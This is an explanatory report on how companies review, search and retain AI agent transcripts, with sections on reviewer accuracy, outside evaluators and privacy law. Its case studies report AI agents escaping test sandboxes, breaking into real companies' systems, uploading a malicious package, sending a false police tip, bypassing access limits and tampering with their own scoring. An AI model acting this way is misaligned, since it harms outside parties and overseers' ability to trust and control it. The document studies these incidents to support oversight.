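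An experiment from the same post suggests how much harm such mistakes could do. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which a model had cheated or could have. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's production models did not behave this badly. The experiment did not directly measure the effect of the wrongly dismissed environments, which may have been few and mild, and the production models had also received a lot of other training.

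Research on rare targets suggests that reviewers demand too much evidence before they pass a case on, so stricter criteria for dismissal are a suitable correction. But reviewers will then also send more harmless cases to the owners, who may stop taking the cases seriously. Anthropic is therefore right to work on the precision of its flags at the same time.

### Planted cases and second readers

A company can test its reviewers by planting transcripts whose correct verdict it already knows. Airports routinely do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and reveals them to the screener immediately afterwards. Undercover investigators also test the whole screening process. In 2015, they got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News.

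If the login company plants two bad transcripts a week for ten weeks and reviewers escalate 16 of the 20, the best estimate of their recall is 80%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, but a test this small would still reveal very low recall. It would also supply one of the figures GovAI wants companies to publish, the share of planted attacks that reviewers escalate.

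Planting known cases may improve reviewers' work as well as measure it. In the 2007 experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback helped people keep a better standard later, when targets were rare and they got no feedback. A company could start each session with a few known cases, half of them bad. It has to remove planted cases from its statistics and tell reviewers which cases were planted before anyone acts on them, for example by trying to warn a victim who doesn't exist. The cases also have to look real, because reviewers who learn to recognise them will be careful only with those.

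Two people can also judge the same transcripts without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose readers A and B both judge 100 transcripts:

| | B finds a problem | B finds no problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| A finds a problem | 10 | 5 |
| A finds no problem | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, but some of that agreement would happen by chance, since both usually answer "no problem". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

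κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each reader finds a problem in 15% of cases, so *p*ₑ = 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, and κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255 ≈ 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Now suppose that both find a problem in only one transcript, each finds a problem in five that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 89. They still agree on 90%, but kappa drops to about 0.11. Nearly all their agreement is about harmless transcripts. Companies should publish the four counts, not just the percentage of agreement. Even a high kappa doesn't prove the readers are right, because two people who trust the same misleading summary will make the same mistake.

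Disagreements between readers help identify unclear definitions. Dubois and colleagues recommend several readers for subjective judgements, such as how harmful something is, but consider one careful reader enough for objective ones. They treated refusals as fairly objective and had one researcher label them. A model's labels matched the researcher's in 99.0% of cases. Few companies should expect such high agreement on questions such as whether an agent was reckless.

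Having two people read each transcript halves the number a team can cover. If each reader independently misses 30% of problems, two readers together would miss only 9%. But a team with time for fifty readings could double-read only 25 transcripts. If 14% of transcripts contain a problem, the team would find about three problems this way, compared with about five if it read fifty transcripts once each. While there is a backlog, the team should read most transcripts once and give a second reader a random sample of those the first reader dismissed.

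### Hidden scores, shorter sessions and written reasons

Seeing a machine's opinion first can badly distort a person's own judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded about 82% and 45% correctly.

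Dubois and colleagues advise that people who check a scanner should see neither its verdicts nor what the researchers expect to find, and should get the transcripts in random order. In routine review, a monitor has flagged everything in the queue, so reviewers can infer its verdict. The company can make this harder by mixing in its random transcripts without marking them. If forty of fifty transcripts come from the queue and ten from a random draw, about 11% of the list is bad, so reviewers have reason to stay alert throughout. In long runs, the tool can hide which transcripts were flagged by opening every one at an action worth checking, such as a payment or a deletion. If an intrusion may be in progress, the reviewer should immediately see everything the monitor found, since speed matters more than an independent verdict.

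The evidence for limiting how much people review in a day is weaker than one might expect. European rules restrict airport screeners to about twenty minutes of continuous image viewing. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) found no benefit from a related measure in a trial of about 1.2 million women in English breast screening. Two people read each woman's mammograms. In half the batches, the second reader took the images in a different order, so that both readers wouldn't reach the same ones when they were tired. The readers found cancer at almost exactly the same rate either way. The batches were short, so the trial doesn't show that someone can read transcripts all day, but it does suggest testing a limit before relying on it, by checking whether reviewers catch fewer planted cases late in a session. The limit should be in hours rather than transcripts, because one transcript may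 take five minutes and another a whole afternoon.

Requiring reviewers to give a written reason for each dismissal takes little effort and seems likely to help, though no experiment has tested it on transcripts. The company can require a line number with each reason and accept only a short list of reasons: the instructions allowed the action, the run was a planned security exercise, or the monitor misread the text. In the login run, a reviewer who wanted to write "routine removal of a stale test" would have to cite the line that permitted it, and would find the engineer's limit instead. The company should also count how often reviewers use each reason. If use of "planned exercise" suddenly doubles without more exercises, someone should reread those cases. A reviewer in a hurry can still paste the same sentence into every form, so someone should reread some of the other dismissals too.

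### Who should read them

Engineers who know the system are the quickest to recognise a real fault. A billing engineer could say in a minute whether the deleted test was out of date. But engineers who know the system also have more reason than others to dismiss a flag, because a confirmed problem may delay their project or embarrass their team. The engineer who started a run should be able to supply facts about it, but someone else should decide.

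Some questions need a specialist. Only someone who knows biology can tell whether a passage would help to make a weapon or just repeats a textbook. Dubois and colleagues suggest recruiting doctors and lawyers through specialised platforms, and using general crowdsourcing platforms for easier judgements. These platforms work for public test data, but they would be a bad way to review transcripts that contain customers' details or company secrets.

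A small group of staff with privacy training and clearance can read sensitive transcripts first and remove names and account numbers before passing the transcripts to a specialist. These staff need the original text because a careless redaction might remove the instruction that misled the agent. The company can record who opened each transcript.

Government testers also have too few people to read transcripts. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how CAISI used AI tools to find cases where agents cheated on its tests, and then fixed the tests. CAISI contributed its lessons to the guide by Dubois and colleagues and advised on the features of Inspect Scout, a free transcript tool that UK AISI built with the firm Meridian Labs. In both the guide and Inspect Scout, checking the scanner is part of the work and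 is done repeatedly, not just once before using it.

### Outside evaluators

These readers all work for the organisation under review, so they can't fully reassure the public. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses problems that arise during training or internal use, and can't show whether a company's monitors cover everything. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to have the same access as employees.

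Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement much like this for METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models. The terms differ considerably, as Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show.

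| Evaluator | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
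| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Many transcripts from past training and tests, and models' raw reasoning | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can appeal disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. METR's first assessment at OpenAI comes closest to an independent transcript review. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will examine transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, choose its own searches, and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed.

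Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

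Conversations with employees matter for transcript review because the reason for a dismissal may exist only in a reviewer's memory or a chat message. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how redaction works in practice. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. Three weeks later, METR stated its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose this and list important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing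 but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies (which METR discloses), and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. A financial auditor with such ties might have to step aside. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they have less force against using it as an additional reader, since it can still find mistakes that the company missed.

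Outsiders who draw their own random list, as the archivists did at the FBI, can make their verdicts easier to trust if they include some transcripts the company dismissed and judge every transcript before seeing the company's verdicts. They can then publish the same four counts as the kappa example, with the company as one reader and themselves as the other. Those counts would give competitors almost nothing to copy, so a company could promise before the work starts not to redact them.

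## Searching stored transcripts after an incident

Routine review covers a small selection of transcripts. After an incident, a company has a narrower question, such as whether other agents have done the same thing, and may have to search months of stored transcripts to answer it. Anthropic did this several times in 2026, and its accounts are useful to other companies partly because they describe what went wrong.

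### Anthropic's searches from July to September

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests on Thursday 23 July. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. By Friday it had found the three incidents that it would later report from 141,006 runs. On Monday it notified the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

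Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent tries queries and follows up on what it finds, so it may never look at some of the stored transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set of runs that the search had missed, which had also had internet access. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out the January break-in.

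Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training environments, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to security. The filter for public internet addresses left 9.2 million, or about 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. It published this result on 9 September, 48 days after the first search began.

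### The steps of a search

Suppose the login company's billing system breaks, and an engineer discovers that a coding agent deleted a billing test two months earlier. The company wants to know whether agents have deleted other tests. It could search in this order:

1. **Stop deletion.** The company suspends automatic deletion before it starts to search, because some transcripts reach the end of their storage period every day. Lawyers call a formal instruction of this kind a legal hold. It should cover all agents, since the company doesn't yet know which ones matter.
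2. **Define the sampling frame.** The company lists every run that could have changed code. It uses the code history and its bills for model use as well as the index of stored transcripts, and it writes down which dates, agents and kinds of work the list covers.
3. **Search for cheap signs.** Ordinary code looks for commands that delete or rename files or tell the test program to skip a test. These signs should be broad, because people will read only a small sample of the transcripts that this step drops.
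4. **Narrow the results with a model.** The model reads each remaining transcript together with the agent's instructions and grades how serious the problem is.
5. **Read by hand.** People read every transcript that the model graded as serious, plus a random sample of those that steps 3 and 4 rejected.
6. **Widen the search.** Each confirmed case suggests new signs and new places to look, so the company goes back to step 2.

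The cheap signs save a lot of money. At the price per run in Phan and colleagues' test of LiteTrajEval, having a small model score 9.2 million transcripts would cost about $53,000, while scoring all 481 million would cost about $2.8 million. Scoring long security tests or using a larger model would cost more, but the ratio would be similar.

### An incomplete sampling frame

The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. People's beliefs about which tests had internet access were a poor basis for the list, because the machines were online by mistake and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had known. Reading the listed runs more carefully could not have uncovered incidents in any runs it left out.

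A list based on what the machines did would be safer. If the company has network logs, it can list every test machine that contacted a public address and then look for the matching transcripts. It can also compile two lists in different ways and compare them. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs, and *m* runs are on both, the estimated total is

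*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose an agentic search lists 9,000 runs with internet access, the network logs list 5,000, and 4,500 are on both lists. The search found 90% of the runs in the logs, so it probably found about 90% of all runs with internet access, which puts the total at about 10,000. The company can immediately read the 500 runs that appear only in the logs, and it can expect about 500 more to be on neither list. The estimate assumes that the two methods miss runs independently. If one partner's machines kept no network logs and the search also missed that partner's runs, the true total would be higher.

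Anthropic found its gap because it had to prepare files for an outsider. A company can do the same check without waiting for an outside investigation. Someone who did not run the search can gather every transcript from one test or one month and compare that set with the search results.

### Clues from confirmed cases

Confirmed incidents can help a company find others. Anthropic reports that the January model reached the internet by the same route as the internal research model did in one of the incidents Anthropic had already found. If investigators had searched all stored transcripts in July for that route, they might have found the January run even without knowing that its test had internet access.

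Four Claude Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same real company. In the transcript Anthropic studied most closely, the model found accounts in the company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com". (CTF stands for "capture the flag", the type of exercise Claude was doing.) Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left the accounts. Investigators could search every transcript for the company's address and these account names. If some of the accounts didn't come from Anthropic's own runs, another organisation's agents may have attacked the company too, but only the company's logs or the other organisation's transcripts could confirm it.

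Clues based on what a model wrote are less reliable. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, so an investigator might have searched for other transcripts with the same description. But according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the January model never described its surroundings that way, and mostly described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise.

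The January run contained other signs of trouble. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. It then tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It tried seven more times and eventually used up its token budget. A rule that flagged repeated failed attempts to stop could have sent this transcript to a reviewer in January, even though such a rule doesn't look for hacking.

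### What "no other cases found" means

If there was another serious break-in that the September scan missed, it could have escaped in several ways:

- Nobody recorded the run, as with the agents that deleted other people's cluster jobs.
- The transcript was not among the 481 million. Anthropic included many of its tests unrelated to security, but not necessarily all of them.
- The transcript contained no address that the filter recognised.
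- Claude reviewed the transcript and failed to recognise the problem. Anthropic's offline monitor made this mistake with the Mythos 5 attack.

The scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but a method that catches only 47% of break-ins would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The test was also fairly easy, since Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. A harder test would be to have people who had not seen the filter or the model's instructions write transcripts of simulated break-ins, and then hide those transcripts in the collection.

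Negative results also depend on which runs a company counts. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had checked its recent internal tests of unreleased models. Among runs that used its own sandbox software, which isolates a test from other systems, it found no cases of a model breaking out to reach off-limits outside resources. It did find that models had used some faulty settings, but without compromising any outside system. The break-ins had happened in Irregular's environment, so this result doesn't cover tests like those.

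The September result was also limited to cases of "similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a fee or an access token to get data, and used URL shorteners to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

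According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, most of these cases came from the review that had begun in July. Anthropic had extended it from security tests to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that allowed this on purpose. It first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins, found none, and then looked for less serious ones. The September and October reports are therefore consistent, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from the first that Claude had done nothing else wrong.

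Rijo also points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs showed these behaviours. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the published examples are rare. Anthropic's review was still going on in October. It was scanning a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, its internal use of Claude and the training environments with internet access.

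### The false police tip

One of the October cases shows how harmless such a run can look at first. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form, saying it might have information about one of the murders.

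CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Claude's transcript could show that it had sent the form, but the website's records were needed to establish that no detective had wasted time on the tip.

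A search for break-ins would probably have missed this run, because filling in a public form doesn't require a stolen password. To find it, Anthropic had to ask a broader question, such as whether Claude had sent false information to anyone real.

Claude sent the tip five days before Anthropic began its July review. With a thirty-day storage period, a search that began with a hold on all transcripts on 23 July would have saved the one containing the tip, but a hold limited to security tests would have let it be deleted on 17 August.

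### Why Anthropic revised its first account

On 30 July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mainly in how people had set up the tests, not in what the models were inclined to do. It based this partly on the models' recorded reasoning, in which they often treated real systems as part of a simulated exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It had since found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task.

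Anthropic first tested whether Claude Mythos 5 had been given clear enough evidence that the systems were real. It showed a fresh copy of the model each tool call's result from the attack, without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly recognised only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet.

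Anthropic also restarted the model just before it committed to uploading the malicious package, and added evidence that the internet was real. In 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, the model wrote that its target might be real. But it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as it had without the extra evidence. If the model had attacked mainly because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, the added evidence should have made the attack less common. The model abandoned its original way of uploading the package only when it was told explicitly that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

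The reruns of Claude Opus 4.7 pointed to a different cause. The model had recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the company's site fell only from about 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read pages or data. Whether the model thought it had permission seems to have mattered more than whether it thought the company was real, so clearer limits in its instructions would probably help.

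The internal research model had looked best in July because it stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, which Anthropic cited as one reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later restarted the model from that point, it stopped the attack in only about 5.5% of reruns. A transcript records only one way a run could have gone, and this one seems to have recorded an unusually good outcome.

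These experiments have weaknesses too. The reruns began partway through an attack, so the model may simply have continued the harmful behaviour already in its context. Models graded the results, and in the longer reruns Claude also wrote the outside systems' responses. Researchers have more experience interpreting a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, so Anthropic trusts these more than the reruns. Some of its researchers disagreed about what the evidence meant.

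A company still has to warn victims before it can do this kind of work. Its first report should focus on what the agent did, when, and whom it affected, and should describe any explanation of the agent's motives as provisional. Even basic facts can need correcting. The day after the September report, Anthropic corrected the time the malicious package had stayed on PyPI from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered from several to one.

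### Evidence from people and other systems

Reviewers can't tell from a model's explanation alone whether it is honest or complete. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) noted that Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that the upload would be a real attack if the internet was real, and had then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. He had already asked Anthropic for evidence from outside the transcripts because the model's explanation might be dishonest or incomplete.

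Casar also asked whether Anthropic or Irregular had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic had conceded in July that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Network logs record traffic regardless of what a model wrote, but they can't show why it acted.

Casar also asked whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity before 23 July. He had good reason to ask, because OpenAI had acknowledged that one of its internal teams noticed its models' unauthorised communication in late May but that nobody escalated it as significant. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack about eight weeks later. Investigators who read only the transcripts might never learn that staff had seen warning signs, so they should also ask the people who ran the agents what they noticed, and search chat messages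 and support tickets for earlier reports.

A company should stop deleting related transcripts as soon as someone reports behaviour they can't explain, without waiting for confirmation that it is serious. Otherwise, the transcripts may be gone before anyone searches them. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after thirty days, those from late May would have been gone by the end of June, well before the public disclosure.

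Fortune mentions six other reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September. To make such reports comparable, companies could give five dates for every case: when the agent acted, when anyone first saw a sign of it, when someone recognised the problem, when the company told those affected, and when it told the public. For the Philadelphia tip, the public knows the first, fourth and fifth dates. For the Hugging Face attack, Casar's letter gives an approximate date for when staff first saw a sign of the problem, which shows that it went unrecognised for some time afterwards.

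### How detection lag affects storage time

The table shows how long the main cases took to come to light and what would have happened to the transcripts under a thirty-day storage period if nobody had stopped deletion.

| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | Detection lag | Under a thirty-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | January | Anthropic gathered files for METR in August | About seven months | Gone by early March |
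| Earliest of the three incidents reported in July | April | Anthropic searched after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months | Gone by the end of May |
| Internal research model's break-in | June | The same search | One to two months | Probably gone before the search |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic widened its review | At most 81 days | Gone on 17 August |

A ninety-day retention period would have kept the police tip, but perhaps not the April transcripts. A six-month period would easily have kept the April transcripts, but not the January ones. The company would have deleted all the January transcripts by the end of July, and Anthropic did not find the missed set until August.

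Stopping deletion on the first day of the search would have helped only a little. With a six-month retention period, a hold placed on 23 July would have saved transcripts from 23 January onwards. If the break-in happened earlier in January, its transcript would already have been deleted.

The lags in the table depend heavily on events outside Anthropic, so they are little help in predicting how long the next problem will take to find. Anthropic found the first three incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure and the fourth because METR needed files. Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three. If OpenAI had made its disclosure in October, the April incidents might have gone unnoticed for six months.

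A company has more control if it searches on a schedule. Suppose it searches everything in storage every *S* months, a search takes *D* months to finish, and it wants each transcript to pass through *k* searches in case the first one misses something. It then needs a storage period of at least

*T* = *kS* + *D*.

With a search every three months, two chances to find each problem, and searches that take a month and a half, *T* is seven and a half months. If the company stops deletion while it searches, it can leave out *D*, which reduces *T* to six months. But scheduled searches cover only the questions people have thought of. The October cases were found after Anthropic changed its question, so some margin is sensible.

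The lags a company has seen also understate how long it needs to keep transcripts, because it can't find problems in transcripts it has already deleted. To find out by how much, it could keep a small random sample for two years and search that too. It could also count how often complaints or victims' reports concern runs whose transcripts no longer exist.

For agents that can reach the internet or change outside systems, keeping the full text for a year seems a reasonable starting point. Anthropic found the January break-in by the end of August, at most eight months later, so a year would have left at least four months to spare. This is easiest to adopt for security tests, since their transcripts mostly describe fictional companies. But the Opus 4.7 runs reached a real company's database, so even these transcripts can contain real people's personal details.

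## Privacy law, minimum retention periods and preservation orders

A company that keeps agent transcripts for a year must be able to justify this under privacy law. Deleting them can also cause legal problems, because some laws set minimum retention periods and a court can order a company to keep records it would normally delete.

### What the GDPR permits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about any identifiable living person. It sets no maximum number of days for storing transcripts. Instead, Article 5 lists principles that each company has to apply to its own case, including these:

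- Purpose limitation means collecting personal data for stated purposes and not using it for incompatible ones. A company that records its coding agents to catch security problems can't simply use the transcripts later to rank its engineers by speed.
- Data minimisation means collecting only what those purposes require. If the login agent needs one test account to check its repair, it shouldn't copy the whole customer table into its transcript.
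- Storage limitation means keeping data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require.

Storage limitation requires a company to justify how long it keeps each class of transcript. The company could defend keeping transcripts of security tests for a year by pointing to the break-in that took Anthropic about seven months to find. That break-in would not justify keeping a support agent's chats about parcels for a year, because customers notice a wrong delivery date within days.

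Article 5 allows longer storage for purely statistical purposes, with safeguards. This may help a company keep the random sample it needs for measuring rates. But according to Recital 162, one of the law's explanatory notes, nobody should use statistical results to support decisions about particular people. A company that wanted to discipline an engineer over a sampled run would need another justification.

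Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Consent rarely works, because employees can't easily refuse their employer and an agent may collect details about people nobody has asked. Most companies would have to rely on legitimate interests, which requires that the company has a genuine interest in monitoring, that the monitoring is necessary for that interest, and that the interests of the people affected don't outweigh it. Under Recital 49, network security counts as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The security argument is much stronger for an agent that can change the live website than for one that writes up meetings.

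Reading a transcript counts as processing personal data, because the definition in Article 4 includes retrieval and consultation, so a company has to justify the reading as well as the storage. It would be hard to argue that ten people needed the whole text if one reviewer could settle the question from a few excerpts.

Reviewers may also see details of people who never used the agent, as may have happened with the database that Claude Opus 4.7 reached. Where the GDPR applies, Article 14 normally requires a company that gets someone's data from another source to tell that person within a month. The company can skip individual notices if they would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

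Employees have additional protection. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. One reason was that the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring. A company should therefore tell its staff that it records their agents' transcripts, that people may read them, and why. In Germany, the works council also has a say over any technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour.

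Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs it. The company has a month to respond, or three if the request is complex. It can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or to meet a duty under EU or national law, but Article 17 has no general exception for AI safety or possible future investigations. If a company relies on legitimate interests and someone objects, it has to show compelling grounds to continue processing their data. It might have such grounds for the transcript of a break-in, but probably not for an ordinary run in the random sample. For an ordinary run, it could usually remove the person's details and keep the rest.

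### California's rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a business to tell people, when it collects their data, how long it intends to keep each category or how it will decide. The business may not keep the data longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. Since 2023 these rules have fully covered employees and job applicants too.

California's right to deletion is narrower than Europe's. It applies to data that the business collected from the person, so it may not cover details that an agent found on someone else's website. A business normally has 45 days to respond to a deletion request, and it can refuse if it reasonably needs the data for security or for fixing errors. A company could therefore keep a flagged transcript more easily in California than in the EU, but it would still need a stated retention period.

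### Minimum storage periods

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers (Article 19) and organisations that use the systems (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

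The EU planned to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

The login company's coding agent would not be high-risk, but an agent that screened its job applicants would be. Even for the screening agent, the Act doesn't explicitly require a full transcript. Article 12 concerns events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. A log of inputs, tool calls, results and versions might be enough without the model's reasoning, although the reasoning would be useful to an investigator.

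Other rules depend on what an agent does and for whom.

| Rule | Records it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---:|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | 6 months |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission, Rule 17a-4 | A broker-dealer's communications about its business | 3 years |
| California employment regulations | Data from automated systems used in decisions such as hiring | 4 years |
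| EU financial markets directive (MiFID II), Article 16 | An investment firm's communications about client orders | 5 years |
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Required security documentation | 6 years |

These periods apply to the relevant records, which may be only a small part of a transcript. If an agent emails a client about a trade, the firm has to keep the email, but not necessarily the 200 web pages that the agent read first. A European duty to retain records also gives the company a legal basis for storing the records it covers and a reason to refuse requests to erase them.

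A company shouldn't copy these periods from someone else's policy without checking them. Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, a template for agent logs, proposes three years for audit entries, five for incident reports and 90 days for technical traces. Its operating rules are sensible. For example, a legal hold overrides every deletion date, and the company keeps a record of each deletion for a year. But it attributes the EU AI Act's six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26, and it cites Colorado's AI Act by the number of an earlier insurance law.

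### Reporting deadlines

Some laws also limit how long a company can spend investigating before it tells the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report such incidents within 72 hours. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the break-ins that Anthropic reported in 2026 probably fall outside it.

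Under Article 33 of the EU's GDPR, a company that uses agents of any kind may have to report a leak of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines by type of harm, some shorter than 72 hours and some longer, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, signatories should also keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

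These deadlines start when a company discovers a problem, so one that seldom reads its transcripts will have few problems to report. Once it does find one, it may have three days to work out what happened and who was affected. That is difficult if the relevant transcripts are spread across several systems and nobody has decided who may open them.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit can disrupt an ordinary deletion schedule, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times had sued it for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other publishers wanted stored ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how often people used ChatGPT to reproduce news articles.

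In January 2025 the publishers in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to a blanket order, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it had not said whether it would separate or anonymise those chats voluntarily. On 13 May Wang ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025).

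The order was hard to reconcile with the GDPR. A company can refuse to erase personal data that it is legally required to keep, but only if the requirement comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American court order doesn't qualify. OpenAI could argue that it needed the chats for legal claims, but it would have struggled to show that an American copyright case required keeping every deleted chat from Europe.

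The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. If people delete incriminating chats more often than other chats, the remaining chats will make infringement look rarer than it is.

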